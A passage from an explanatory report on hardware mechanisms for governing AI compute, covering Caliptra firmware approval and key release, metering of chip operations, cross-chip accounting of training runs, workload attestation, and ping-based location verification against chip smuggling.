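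Caliptra supplies the approval signal, but the chip designer has to build the circuit that acts on it. The draft requires that firmware not run or be used before Caliptra approves it, and CHIPS Alliance gives recommendations for meeting this requirement. It also states that any logic outside the subsystem is "custom to the SoC design", where the SoC (system on a chip) is the host chip.

Two accelerators could therefore contain the same Caliptra subsystem but block different things. One might connect a GO wire to every internal processor, while the other relies on MCU firmware to act on the replies. CHIPS Alliance limits variation inside the subsystem by requiring manufacturers that use the Caliptra trademark to take the core, the MCU and several other components without changes. The trademark does not cover the circuits that the GO wires connect to, so a regulator would have to examine each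 chip design to know what a cleared GO bit stops.

### Clearing the bit during a live update

Data centres want to update firmware without interrupting customers, so the GO bit must be able to change while the chip is working. The draft describes a live update of the MCU's firmware in these steps:

1. The MCU receives the new firmware and puts it in a staging area of memory. It may also send Caliptra a new manifest.
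2. Caliptra hashes the staged copy and compares it with the latest manifest.
3. If the hashes match, Caliptra waits until the MCU passes on a command to activate the update.
4. Caliptra clears the GO bit, and the signal on the wire drops.
5. The control hardware interrupts the MCU, waits for it to confirm that it has reached a safe stopping point, and then holds it in reset.
6. Caliptra copies the new firmware into the MCU's memory and sets the GO bit again.
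7. The control hardware releases the MCU, which starts the new firmware.

The staged copy could change between the check in step 2 and the copying in step 6. The 2.1 runtime specification guards against this by having Caliptra authorise the firmware again after reloading it.

For other processors in the chip, Caliptra compares the new hashes with those of the firmware already running and sets GO bits for the pieces that have changed. Circuits and firmware specific to that chip then install the updates.

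This sequence shows that Caliptra can withdraw an approval while the chip is on, which a scheme for expiring licences would also need. But it is a weak emergency stop. In the draft, Caliptra clears the bit as part of an update, after a command that comes through the MCU, and the draft does not link this to a deadline or a usage limit. The hardware also waits for the MCU's confirmation in step 5, and the draft mentions no time limit for it, so hostile MCU firmware could apparently delay the reset by never replying.

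Even a successful reset of the MCU need not interrupt the workload. CHIPS Alliance wants live updates to avoid timeouts in work already under way, and it requires the host chip to hold requests to the MCU, for example in a buffer, while the MCU restarts. An accelerator built to this requirement could keep multiplying matrices while its MCU was in reset. To make the GO bit stop that work, a designer would need to connect the bit to the accelerator's data path and add a rule for when Caliptra should clear it.

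### Firmware that needs a key

Version 2.1 adds another way to control what the MCU runs. The chip maker can encrypt the MCU's firmware, so a chip needs a decryption key as well as a valid manifest. Caliptra loads the encrypted file into the MCU's memory but does not set the GO bit. The MCU's ROM then derives or imports the key and has Caliptra decrypt the file in place. Caliptra checks the encrypted file's hash before decrypting it.

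The MCU's ROM then sends Caliptra a request to activate the firmware. In the current procedure, the request carries a flag that skips the steps of a live update, including the second authorisation. CHIPS Alliance restricts the flag so that nobody can use it to bypass those checks. Caliptra accepts the flag only if the chip booted in encrypted mode, the MCU's GO bit is still zero, and the request includes the MCU's firmware.

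A chip without access to the key cannot start this firmware, even if it holds a complete, properly signed copy. The specifications let the MCU either derive the key from secrets already in the chip or import it. Deriving the key means no outside party has to take part in the boot, whereas the supplier of an imported key could refuse to provide it.

### A drive that needs a key to read its data

OCP L.O.C.K. (Layered Open-source Cryptographic Key management) applies the same principle to data. OCP is the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes data-centre hardware designs. Microsoft says it developed L.O.C.K. with Google, Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm, and that L.O.C.K. is part of Caliptra 2.1. Version 1.0 of the specification is dated September 2025 (CHIPS Alliance, 2025), but the current text includes later changes that have no date or version number yet.

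Caliptra's key release feature is meant to let cloud companies reuse old drives. Many drives encrypt everything they store, so destroying the encryption key should make the data unreadable. But cloud companies do not trust drives to destroy every copy of the key, so by default they destroy the drives.

In an ordinary self-encrypting drive, the drive's own firmware handles these keys, and a bug could leak them. L.O.C.K. gives that job to Caliptra. The drive's firmware can ask Caliptra to create or load a key but never sees the key. Caliptra writes the key directly into the encryption engine, the circuit that encrypts data as it enters storage and decrypts it as it leaves. Without the right key, the engine cannot decrypt the stored data.

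Caliptra can recover a data key only if it has several other keys. In simplified form:

> epoch key = KDF(soft epoch key, hard epoch key)
>
> protecting secret = KDF(epoch key, data owner's key, other parties' keys)

KDF is again a one-way key derivation function. The protecting secret either decrypts the stored data key or is used to compute it.

| Input | Where it comes from | What happens without it |
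|---|---|---|
| Soft epoch key | The drive's rewritable memory, under the control of its firmware | All data on the drive become unreadable |
| Hard epoch key | A seed in the fuses and the chip's device secret; only Caliptra's hardware can see the key | All data on the drive become unreadable |
| Data owner's key | The nominal owner of the data | That owner's data stay unreadable |
| Other parties' keys (optional) | Stored in encrypted form, and unlocked by access keys that the parties hold | The data tied to those keys stay unreadable |

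The optional keys are the closest precedent for a governance scheme, because they let an outside party withhold consent. Each party holds an access key that the drive never stores permanently. To consent, the party encrypts its access key so that only Caliptra can decrypt it, then sends it through the server that contains the drive. The server cannot read the access key or reuse an old message. A formal standard, Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Storage Feature Set* (April 2026), also covers multiparty authorisation for storage encryption keys.

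Once a party has consented by sending its access key, Caliptra keeps that party's part of the secret available under a temporary key, which is lost at the next cold reset. The encryption engine also drops its data keys when the drive loses power or when the drive's firmware commands it to. A party that withdraws consent mid-session must therefore rely on the firmware to issue that command or on a power cut.

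### What the drive has to supply

L.O.C.K. works because all the user's data passes through the drive's encryption engine, so controlling the key is enough to control access to the data. Caliptra does not include this engine. Slides by Huffman and Prewitt (2024) list the engine and the controller firmware as existing parts of a drive and only the key management block as new. Drive makers had already done the hardest work, building a circuit that encrypts data as fast as the drive transfers it.

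The manufacturer has to give Caliptra a way to reach the engine. CHIPS Alliance (2025) lists registers for the key, auxiliary data, control commands and metadata such as the range of storage the key covers. Caliptra writes to them through a hardware connection that exists only in the subsystem, so a chip that uses Caliptra in passive mode cannot support L.O.C.K. The designer chooses the destination address and enables the feature with a hardware connection that software cannot change. Caliptra's hardware locks the address during each boot, which stops malicious firmware from redirecting the key later.

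CHIPS Alliance's draft main specification places the security boundary at the point where Caliptra writes the key to this address. The chip maker is responsible beyond that point. An engine that exposed its keys would defeat the scheme even if Caliptra worked perfectly, so CHIPS Alliance expects products to go through an outside security review.

The same draft describes a weakness on Caliptra's side, where the firmware briefly handles a version of the data key protected by only one layer of encryption while loading it. Malicious firmware that obtained this version could release the key to the engine without the owner's key or any other party's consent. The draft's remedy is for the firmware to erase this version immediately after use, so enforcing the need for outside parties' consent depends partly on Caliptra's firmware being sound. An attacker who compromised the firmware after the erasure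 could create new data keys but could not recover an earlier one without going through the protected loading procedure.

### What the owner can still do

An outside party that withholds consent locks particular data, but the drive remains usable. CHIPS Alliance allows data keys that involve no outside party, so that L.O.C.K. works with older storage standards. An owner who cannot unlock one set of data could therefore create such a key and store other data on the drive, unless the drive's firmware prevents it.

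L.O.C.K. also does not count or limit how much the engine uses a key after Caliptra releases it. An encryption standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) limits each key to 2⁴⁴ blocks of 128 bits, or about 281 terabytes, but CHIPS Alliance puts this limit outside the scope of L.O.C.K. and leaves the drive's firmware to enforce it.

An accelerator is harder to control with keys than a drive is. A drive's encryption engine needs the correct key to return the user's data, but an accelerator's arithmetic circuits can multiply numbers without a key. Releasing the key to a model's weights only to approved chips would control who can load the model, but not how long a chip could run it after loading. The owner could also train a different model on unencrypted data. To make the arithmetic depend on a key, a designer would have to add a circuit to the accelerator's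 data path that stops computation when the key is missing.

Like a boot report, the GO bits depend only on the firmware, so an operator with approved firmware can receive every approval and still start a forbidden training run.

Firmware approval can still support a limit on computation indirectly. Suppose the only firmware on the manifest keeps a usage log, the manufacturer requires its own signature on any new manifest, and the designer has used the GO wires to block unapproved firmware. The operator then cannot substitute a version without the log. The log's accuracy would depend on what the approved firmware can observe of the accelerator's work.

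## Measuring how much computing a chip has done

A usage log could measure computation by recording arithmetic operations, busy clock cycles, memory and network traffic, or energy use. Legal thresholds, such as the EU's, are set in arithmetic operations. The other quantities are often easier to record, but converting them into operations requires additional information.

### Cycles and operations

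Nvidia's data-centre GPUs multiply matrices in dedicated circuits called Tensor Cores. Matrix multiplication makes up nearly all the arithmetic in a large language model, so a count that ignores the rest of the chip loses little. The GPUs already report the share of clock cycles in which the Tensor Cores are busy. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, combined that share with the clock speed to measure how fully Nvidia's GPUs were working. Multiplying the result by the chip's peak rate gives an estimate of operations:

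> operations per second ≈ busy share of cycles × (clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed) × peak operations per second

An Nvidia H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Suppose its Tensor Cores are busy for half of all cycles and its clock runs at 1.48 GHz, below its maximum of 1.83 GHz. The chip then performs about 400 trillion operations a second, or 40% of its peak.

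The peak rate depends on the number format. An H100 performs twice as many operations per cycle on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the same readings could also correspond to 8 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Training runs often mix formats. For one such run, Pedersen and colleagues averaged the peak rates, weighting them by the number of operations done in each format. This method doesn't work for a meter, because it requires the operation counts that the meter is meant to measure.

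A meter could instead count busy cycles separately for each number format. Nvidia's monitoring interface offers part of this breakdown on Hopper chips (the H100's generation) and later ones. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) lists separate metrics for integer, double-precision and half-precision Tensor Core work, but none for 8-bit or 4-bit floating-point work.

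Counting operations directly avoids the conversion, but the total can include operations on padding. GPUs multiply matrices in fixed-size tiles and fill incomplete tiles with zeroes. In Pedersen and colleagues' tests, this padding increased the operation count by 2–3% on average for large matrices whose dimensions suited the tiles, and sometimes by more than 50% for small ones. A hardware counter includes the padding, whereas developers usually calculate operations from the model's design, which excludes it. A regulator would need to specify which figure a threshold refers to.

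Developers' own figures can be much less accurate. In a 288-GPU training job at Nvidia, the training software used the wrong dimensions for part of the model and overstated the number of operations about threefold. An honest developer making an error of that size could report 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations for a run of 4 × 10²⁴ and wrongly place it above the EU's threshold. The hardware counters revealed the mistake, although they also gave a higher figure than the corrected calculation (26% of peak against 18%).

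### Traffic and energy

Memory and network traffic reveal more about the kind of work than about its amount. A program may perform thousands of operations on each number it loads, or only one. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy using nine standard GPU readings taken once a second, including memory use and traffic to the host. They assumed that hardware stops a chip's owner from disabling or falsifying the readings. Network traffic can also show which chips worked together, which matters when a threshold applies to a whole training run.

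A meter on the power cable can measure energy use from outside the chip, where the operator's software can't reach it. But the energy an operation uses varies with the number format, the values being multiplied and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. Many low-energy operations can therefore draw the same power as fewer high-energy ones. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured Nvidia A100 GPUs in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* and concluded that power readings alone put only a weak limit on hidden computation. The limit becomes much tighter if the verifier can also rerun the declared work under known conditions.

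| Quantity | What it misses |
|---|---|
| Busy clock cycles | The number format, and so the operations in each cycle |
| Operations | Whether the work was useful, and which training run it belonged to |
| Memory and network traffic | How much arithmetic the chip did on each piece of data |
| Energy | The cost of each operation, which the operator can change |

### Counters built for debugging

Pedersen and colleagues' measure is the closest published work to a functioning meter. They compared it with the training software's figures on 608 jobs, and the average difference was 6.2 percentage points. In jobs with at least 768 GPUs, the difference was consistently below 5 points. On a later run with 6,144 GPUs, followed for 711 hours, the two figures agreed to within one point on average. So when the operator cooperates, existing counters can give a fairly good estimate for a large job.

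Besides its Tensor Core counters, the H100 has counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses and power consumption, according to Ansari's summary of a 2024 RAND report by Kulp and colleagues. Others measure traffic over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs, and PCIe, the standard connection between a GPU and its host computer. Kulp and colleagues suggested adapting these counters for governance.

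Engineers use such counters to find out why a program is slow, so they may want to set a counter to zero before a test, choose which events it records, or switch it off afterwards. Each of these controls also gives an operator a way to hide work. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, warn that someone with privileged access to the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the counters, and that the H100 has no built-in sealed log.

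The Tensor Core counter averages over 30 seconds at most, and the clock reading is a snapshot of a speed that can change several times a second. An engineer can judge a program's efficiency from a sample of these readings, but a meter has to cover the whole month, since an operator could do undeclared work in any period it skips.

Ansari considers adapted counters the cheapest approach to metering but the weakest against an adversary. Ansari recommends them in the near term for domestic regulation of cooperative cloud companies.

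### From the counter to the verifier

A chip designer could build a signed usage report from functions that Caliptra already has. It might work like this:

1. The accelerator runs a job, and a hardware counter adds up its operations.
2. The host chip's management firmware reads the counter and adds the increase to a running total.
3. Once an hour, the firmware writes the total to a log and sends Caliptra a hash of the new entry. Caliptra extends one of registers 4 to 30 with the hash.
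4. A verifier sends a random number. Caliptra signs it together with the register values.
5. The operator returns the signature, the certificates and the log, which the verifier checks in the same way as a boot report.

Alternatively, in step 3, the firmware could use Caliptra's DPE service to sign each hourly total directly. The verifier could then read one report without replaying a log. But each signature would cover only its own report, so the reports would need consecutive numbers for the verifier to detect whether an operator had withheld an unfavourable one. With a register, the replay fails if the operator removes an old entry.

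A report that passes every check proves that a particular chip, running particular firmware, reported a particular number, but not that the number is correct. Suppose an accelerator sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for a day, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ in total. The approved firmware reads the counter only at midnight, and the operator's software resets it at noon. The firmware then reports 1.7 × 10¹⁹ operations. The chip is genuine, its firmware is on the approved list, the log matches the register and the random number is fresh, so the signed evidence doesn't reveal that half the day's operations are missing.

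Firmware that read the counter every second would narrow this gap, because it would detect when the count fell and would lose at most about a second of work. It would be harder to detect that the operator had switched the counter off, because the readings would resemble those of an idle chip. A power meter could help, even though it is imprecise. If the chip draws full power while its log shows no work, the log is wrong. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) recommends combining independent sources because an attacker would have to falsify all of them consistently.

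### What a sound path would need

Only the arithmetic circuits should be able to increase the counter, and no software the operator controls should be able to reset it, pause it or change what it counts. The reading must also reach the approved firmware without passing through the operator's software, because a driver on the host computer, for example, could replace the number before the firmware hashed it.

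Attestation today mostly happens before a chip starts work. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the attestation exchange for its GPUs is "typically a one-time startup event". To meter computing, the firmware would have to take readings continuously while the chip works, and the verifier would have to confirm that approved firmware ran throughout. Caliptra's cumulative registers can help the verifier confirm this.

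The running total must also survive cold resets, so it needs protected storage outside Caliptra's registers. If the firmware saves the total once an hour, an accidental power cut loses at most 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations at the rate above. But an operator who deliberately cut the power every 59 minutes could keep almost all of a month's work out of the record, though the job would have to restart each time. The capacitor that O'Gara and colleagues suggest would prevent this by powering one last save. The verifier could also count any unexplained gap as time at full speed, so that the operator would gain nothing by creating one. The storage would also need a monotonic counter to stop the operator from restoring an earlier, lower total.

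No chip is known to have this whole path. In November 2026, Kimpson and colleagues wrote that tamper-resistant ways to read a chip's usage data, and attested firmware to monitor it, "do not yet exist".

Monfared and colleagues explored a way to do without trusted counters. A verifier sends the GPU a test, such as a large matrix multiplication with randomly generated inputs, and times how long the correct answer takes. A GPU that is busy with other work takes longer to reply. Other tests use searches for particular hash values, calculations whose steps must run in sequence, and checks of whether data is in the GPU's own memory. These tests give evidence about how busy a GPU is when they arrive, but they don't measure how much computing it does between tests. An operator might also evade them by pausing the hidden job or answering with a spare GPU of the same type. Monfared and colleagues present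 the results as heuristic signs of use rather than proof against a determined adversary.

### One training run, 10,000 totals

Even a perfect meter on every chip would not be enough to apply a threshold to a training run. Take a run of 10²⁵ operations on 10,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second:

> combined speed = 10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second
>
> duration = 10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days
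>
> work per chip = 4 × 10¹⁴ × 2.5 million = 10²¹ operations

Each chip performs one ten-thousandth of the run. Its total would be the same if the 10,000 chips had spent the month on 1,000 unrelated jobs, each using ten chips and only 10²² operations. A verifier therefore has to know which chips contributed to the same model. Totals for each building aren't enough, because several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train one model together, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. If two such sites shared this run, each would record 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half the threshold.

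Scher and Thiergart describe a method of elimination they call compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier checks the entries, and the operator shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. The run above takes about 6.9 million chip-hours. A site with 10,000 chips has 87.6 million a year, so the operator would have to explain at least 92% of them. If the verifier assumes that the chips could have run at the H100's full 16-bit rate during the unexplained time, the operator would have to explain nearly 97%. Operators with more chips would have to explain a larger share, because the same run would use a smaller fraction of their chip-hours.

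This approach can work with fairly crude meters, since it mostly requires knowing when a chip was busy and what it was running. However, the verifier has to check the explanations, for instance by rerunning samples of the declared work on computers that both sides trust.

### Counting each operation once

Petrie and Aarne propose joining the records directly by attaching a count to the data that chips exchange. The simplest version would attach one number to each message, but this would lead to double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result and count to chip B. B performs another 1,000 and returns its result with a total of 3,000. If A adds that to its own 2,000, it records 5,000 operations, although the two chips have done only 3,000.

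Their solution is to keep a separate entry for each chip. Each chip starts with a new session identifier and a count of zero, and sends its whole log with every message. The receiving chip compares that log with its own and keeps the higher count for each source. After the exchange above, A's log has 2,000 operations for A and 1,000 for B. The total stays correct however many times the chips exchange results. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a log for a million sources would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators routinely exchange.

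A chip sending a long message might send its log first and continue computing while it transmits the rest, so the log would be out of date before the message ended. Petrie and Aarne would add an allowance for this work in advance and stop the transmission if the chip exceeded it. Because the receiver keeps the highest count instead of adding successive ones, the error from the allowance doesn't grow with each message.

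An operator could also try to launder operations by stopping a run just below the limit, copying out the half-trained model, and loading it into a supposedly new run as ordinary data. To counter this, the log would record a hash of all data loaded from outside. Either an auditor would have to vouch for the data, or the operator would have to prove that it had existed for some minimum time. Petrie and Aarne calculate that with a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month minimum, reaching 10²⁷ by repeated restarts would take at least 30 months.

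The scheme also misses some work, because it counts only work that contributed to data a chip sent on. If a chip generates 100 practice answers for training and discards 99, the work on the discarded answers may never reach another chip's log. More importantly, Petrie and Aarne assume that each chip's own count is already reliable, so their method combines the counts without correcting errors in them.

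Caliptra could play only a small part in this scheme. It can sign the hash of a finished log, but its mailbox is far too slow to attach logs to the traffic between accelerators. Petrie and Aarne give that job to a separate guarantee processor that the data must pass through.

### Attesting the workload itself

A verifier who knew exactly which program had run could calculate the number of operations from the code. Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix takes 2 × M × N × K operations, and a training program repeats known multiplications a known number of times. The verifier would not need to rely on a formula in the developer's software, like the one that was wrong by a factor of three.

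Confidential computing could provide evidence about the program a chip runs. It runs software in a protected environment whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or change, and attests to what is inside. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how the GPU joins such an environment on the host's processor. The GPU has its own root of trust and secure boot.

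Companies have begun to extend this evidence from start-up to training. Petrie and Aarne describe work by Mithril Security and EQTY Lab towards credible records of how a developer trained a model. In EQTY Lab's approach, keys in the processor and GPU sign a record of the software present at the start, and a temporary key then signs any code or data loaded later. An auditor with the full logs can check whether the training went as described. Developers may not want to reveal those logs, so a program inside the protected environment could check them and issue a signed result.

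That program would need to determine what the code it was checking does. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists this as an open research problem, because a developer might disguise what the workload does even when the system software is trustworthy.

Until recently, the technology also covered too few chips for large-scale training. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne reported that Nvidia's early version worked only within a single server. Hopper GPUs had a multi-GPU mode, but it did not encrypt the NVLink traffic between them, according to a reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts this traffic and supports confidential computing across up to eight GPUs. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a larger system, Vera Rubin NVL72, with 72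 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one protected domain. The 10,000-chip run would still span 139 such domains, and a verifier would have to combine their records.

Measuring a chip's computing can also compromise privacy. On the H100, Nvidia disables all performance counters when confidential computing is fully on, because an attacker could use detailed readings to infer what a protected program is doing. The mode that gives the best evidence about the software therefore disables the existing way to measure computing. A separate developer mode allows profiling, and the attestation report shows when it is in use. A future chip might keep a protected total and release it only once a day, which would probably reveal much less than readings taken every second.

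Workload attestation also covers only what runs inside the protected environment. An operator could provide an accurate record of one training run while other chips in the same building, with confidential computing switched off, trained something else. To rule that out, a verifier would still need a reliable total of the computing done by every chip, or an account of how nearly every chip-hour was used.

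## Verifying where a chip is

An operator can account for nearly every chip-hour only if the verifier knows which chips the operator has, and smuggled chips disappear from the records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (units of computing power equal to one Nvidia H100) reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's AI computing power. Indictments and investigative reporting point to nearly 300,000, and the rest is inferred, undetected smuggling.

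Location verification is meant to expose this kind of diversion, and it demands less of the chip than metering does.

### Timing a signed reply

The check uses trusted servers at known places, called landmarks. A single measurement works like this:

1. A landmark picks a random number, starts its clock and sends the number to the chip.
2. Software on the chip's host computer passes the number to the root of trust.
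3. The root of trust signs the number with a key that belongs to that chip alone.
4. The host sends the signature back, and the landmark stops its clock.
5. The landmark checks the signature and certificates, then converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

At the speed of light, a signal covers about 300,000 km a second. It has to make the trip twice, so a round-trip time *t* gives

> maximum distance = *c* × *t* ÷ 2

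where *c* is the speed of light. A reply after 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 300,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km away. Light moves through glass fibre at roughly two-thirds of that speed, so over an ordinary internet connection the same reply implies at most about 1,000 km.

| Round-trip time | Maximum distance at light speed | Maximum distance in fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 150 km | 100 km |
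| 5 milliseconds | 750 km | 500 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |
| 15 milliseconds | 2,250 km | 1,500 km |

A cautious verifier would use the light-speed figures. Radio waves in air travel at almost the full speed of light, so a smuggler with a chain of radio links could send signals faster than the fibre figures allow.

Suppose a company in Jakarta buys an accelerator, and the nearest landmark is in Singapore, about 900 km away. The chip replies in 10 milliseconds, so it must be within 1,500 km of Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip can't be there or on the Chinese mainland. A prompt reply to a second landmark would narrow the area to where the two circles overlap.

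The owner can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light. A delay makes the chip seem further away, which doesn't help an owner who wants a smuggled chip to seem close. The owner can't send the reply early either, because they can't predict the random number. If a decoy computer in Jakarta forwards the challenge to a chip in China, the extra journey measurably lengthens the response time.

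A slow reply therefore proves very little. The network may be congested, or a firewall may have delayed the message. A chip that doesn't reply may be in China, but it may also be broken, switched off or in a warehouse. Timing can confirm that a chip is where its owner says it is, but it seldom shows where a missing chip has gone.

### The cost of a slow signature

The time the landmark measures includes the time the chip takes to sign, so every 5 milliseconds of signing adds 750 km to the light-speed bound. If signing took 5 milliseconds in the Jakarta example, the total would rise to 15 milliseconds and the circle would grow to 2,250 km. The circle would then reach Hainan, so the check would no longer rule out China.

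A landmark in Jakarta would solve the problem there, because the travel time would be close to zero and the bound would fall to about 750 km. However close the landmark is, though, the signing time sets a minimum radius for the circle. Hanoi is about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark in Hanoi would need to receive the signed reply within about 0.9 milliseconds to be sure that a chip was still in Vietnam.

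The verifier could subtract the signing time only if it were certain of the shortest time in which a chip could sign. If it subtracted 5 milliseconds and an owner found a way to sign in 1 millisecond, the chip could be 600 km further away than the calculated limit.

Another cryptographic solution, distance bounding, takes the signature out of the timed exchange. The chip and the landmark first agree on a temporary secret. The chip then answers the timed challenge with a short calculation that uses this secret, and signs a record of the exchange afterwards, when speed no longer matters. The calculation can take microseconds, but the chip would need a fast route between its network connection and the circuit that holds the secret.

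### What a root of trust supplies

A root of trust like Caliptra provides the key and the certificates that tie that key to one genuine chip. An ordinary internet "ping", a short message sent to get a reply from a computer, lacks this protection, so a machine close to the landmark could answer in the chip's place.

Caliptra also provides evidence of which firmware is answering. If an operator installed altered firmware to copy the chip's signing key to a decoy in an approved country, the key's certificate would show the altered firmware's hash, and the landmark could reject the reply. Passive mode is enough, since nothing has to block the firmware.

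Unlike a usage meter, the location check doesn't require trusted software between the chip and the outside world. An operator's driver can't forge the signature, so it can only delay the message or drop it.

Caliptra doesn't guarantee a response time. Its mailbox handles one request at a time, so a challenge may have to wait, and the DPE service derives a new key pair before each signature. These delays don't matter for a boot report, but in location verification they widen the circle within which the chip could be. Someone also has to build and run the landmarks, which are separate from the chip. Finally, a signature can't prove that the key is still inside the chip. Whether the key stays there depends on how well the chip resists physical attack.

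*GeoFINDR* (2025), a paper on checking where cloud companies run their customers' software, does not cover the location of data because cloud companies keep several copies of it. The same reasoning applies to keys, since timing locates whatever holds the key. It locates the chip only if the chip has the only copy.

### Accuracy in field tests

Cables rarely run straight and routers add delays, so the light-speed circle is usually much larger than it needs to be. Researchers often narrow it by calibrating the landmarks against each other. In one early method that *GeoFINDR* describes, the landmarks ping one another, and a linear regression on the results gives the typical relation between delay and distance. The landmarks then ping the target and use that relation to mark out the areas where it might be.

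In experiments, timing measurements have achieved a median error below 100 km. An error of that size would be small enough to distinguish Jakarta from southern China, but half the errors were larger, and errors matter more near a border. Calibrated estimates are also easier to manipulate than the strict bound. Because they convert delay into distance, an owner can shift the estimated position by delaying replies to only some landmarks.

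A test on uncooperative targets gave more mixed results. *How to Catch when Proxies Lie* (Weinberg, Cho and colleagues, 2018) used ping times to locate 2,269 proxy servers, which let internet users appear to be in another country. About a third were definitely not in the country their operators advertised, and another third might not have been. For that last group, the area where the server could be included more than one country. An export inspector using ping times to locate a chip would face the same uncertainty.

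Checking AI chips should be easier in some ways than checking proxy servers, which don't sign their replies. The researchers also couldn't place landmarks wherever they wanted when locating those servers. An export licence names a destination, so a regulator only has to check whether the chip is there. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (2019) describes two systems in which trusted servers measure delays to verify that a machine is inside a particular region. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative US think tank, reports that delay-based location has also worked in a demonstration on Nvidia H100s. A demonstration with a willing owner shows that existing chips can answer the challenge, but not that the system would work against a smuggler.

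### Satellites, inspectors and declarations

Satellite positioning is an alternative, but it is harder to use in servers than in phones. Servers sit in metal racks inside large buildings, where satellite signals are weak, so each one would need a connection to an outdoor antenna. Civilian signals are also fairly easy to imitate. An owner could play a false signal into the antenna, and the chip would produce a valid signature for the wrong coordinates.

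Internet addresses are even weaker evidence of location. A virtual private network (VPN) can give a machine an address in another country, and the databases that match addresses to places contain errors. Of 6,042 relays in the Tor anonymity network, researchers found 194 in a different country from the one a database listed.

On-site inspections give direct evidence, but they take time and staff. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the resources of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, as "extremely constrained". Companies can also fool inspectors. *AI Chip Smuggling*, from the Bloomsbury Intelligence and Security Institute, warns that a company can pass an audit by showing non-functional replica servers after moving the real chips elsewhere.

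A root of trust could help on-site inspectors detect replica chips. An inspector beside a server could send each accelerator a random number and check the signature it returns, and a replica without the chip's key would fail. However, an owner who knows the date of a visit can still bring relocated chips back for the day.

Company declarations are the least expensive form of evidence about where a chip is, and the weakest. US policy documents sometimes call these written statements "attestations", although they involve no cryptography. They deter firms that have something to lose from a false statement, but a smuggler's shell company may have nothing to lose.

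| Method | What it relies on | How an owner could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed timing | A key that stays in the chip, and trusted landmarks nearby | Extract the key, or stop replying |
| Satellite positioning | A genuine signal reaching the chip | Supply a false signal |
| Internet address | Accurate databases and honest routing | Use a VPN |
| On-site inspection | Inspectors who arrive without warning | Show replicas, or move chips before the visit |
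| Company declaration | The company's honesty | Lie |

### Leads for investigators

The most detailed assessment of these methods is *Tracking AI Chips*, which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen wrote for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in September 2026. They compared the methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and found signed timing, which they call "ping-based location verification", and physical inspections the most feasible. They judged timing more robust than inventory software, other forms of geolocation, video inspections, and inspections in which owners mail in their chips.

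They recommend one central timing system, with inspectors to follow up on suspicious results. In a companion cost-benefit analysis, CSET found timing more cost-effective than inspections. Its advantage grows with the number of chips, because a landmark can check another thousand with little extra effort, while an inspector has to visit them.

The two methods complement each other. If a country has imported 100,000 accelerators and 97,000 of them reply quickly enough to prove that they are still there, inspectors can concentrate on the other 3,000, starting with any buyer whose chips all stopped replying in the same week. Most of the 3,000 may have innocent explanations, but inspectors have far fewer chips to check.

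CSET describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial" and expects the main benefits to be leads for investigators and higher costs for smugglers. Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen also conclude that significant shortcomings reduce the system's net value and have received too little attention. They are therefore cautious about an immediate mandate. Regulators would at first let each responsible company choose its own method. After a testing period, BIS would decide whether to require a particular one.

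They propose that a single body keep track of where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. Without such a record, a landmark might show that a chip is in Malaysia, but no one would know it should be in Japan. They also propose that a third party certified by BIS operate the landmarks, to avoid conflicts of interest such as a chip designer having to look for evidence against its own customers.

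Brass and Aarne made this case earlier in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). They too expected location data to help regulators direct investigations and find stolen or missing chips, and they stressed that the method had to work even when owners had strong reasons to lie. They also looked ahead to chips that a regulator could slow or lock remotely if they turned up in the wrong place. The CSET paper, published two years later, supports much the same technical approach but makes more guarded claims about how much it would help enforcement.

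### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

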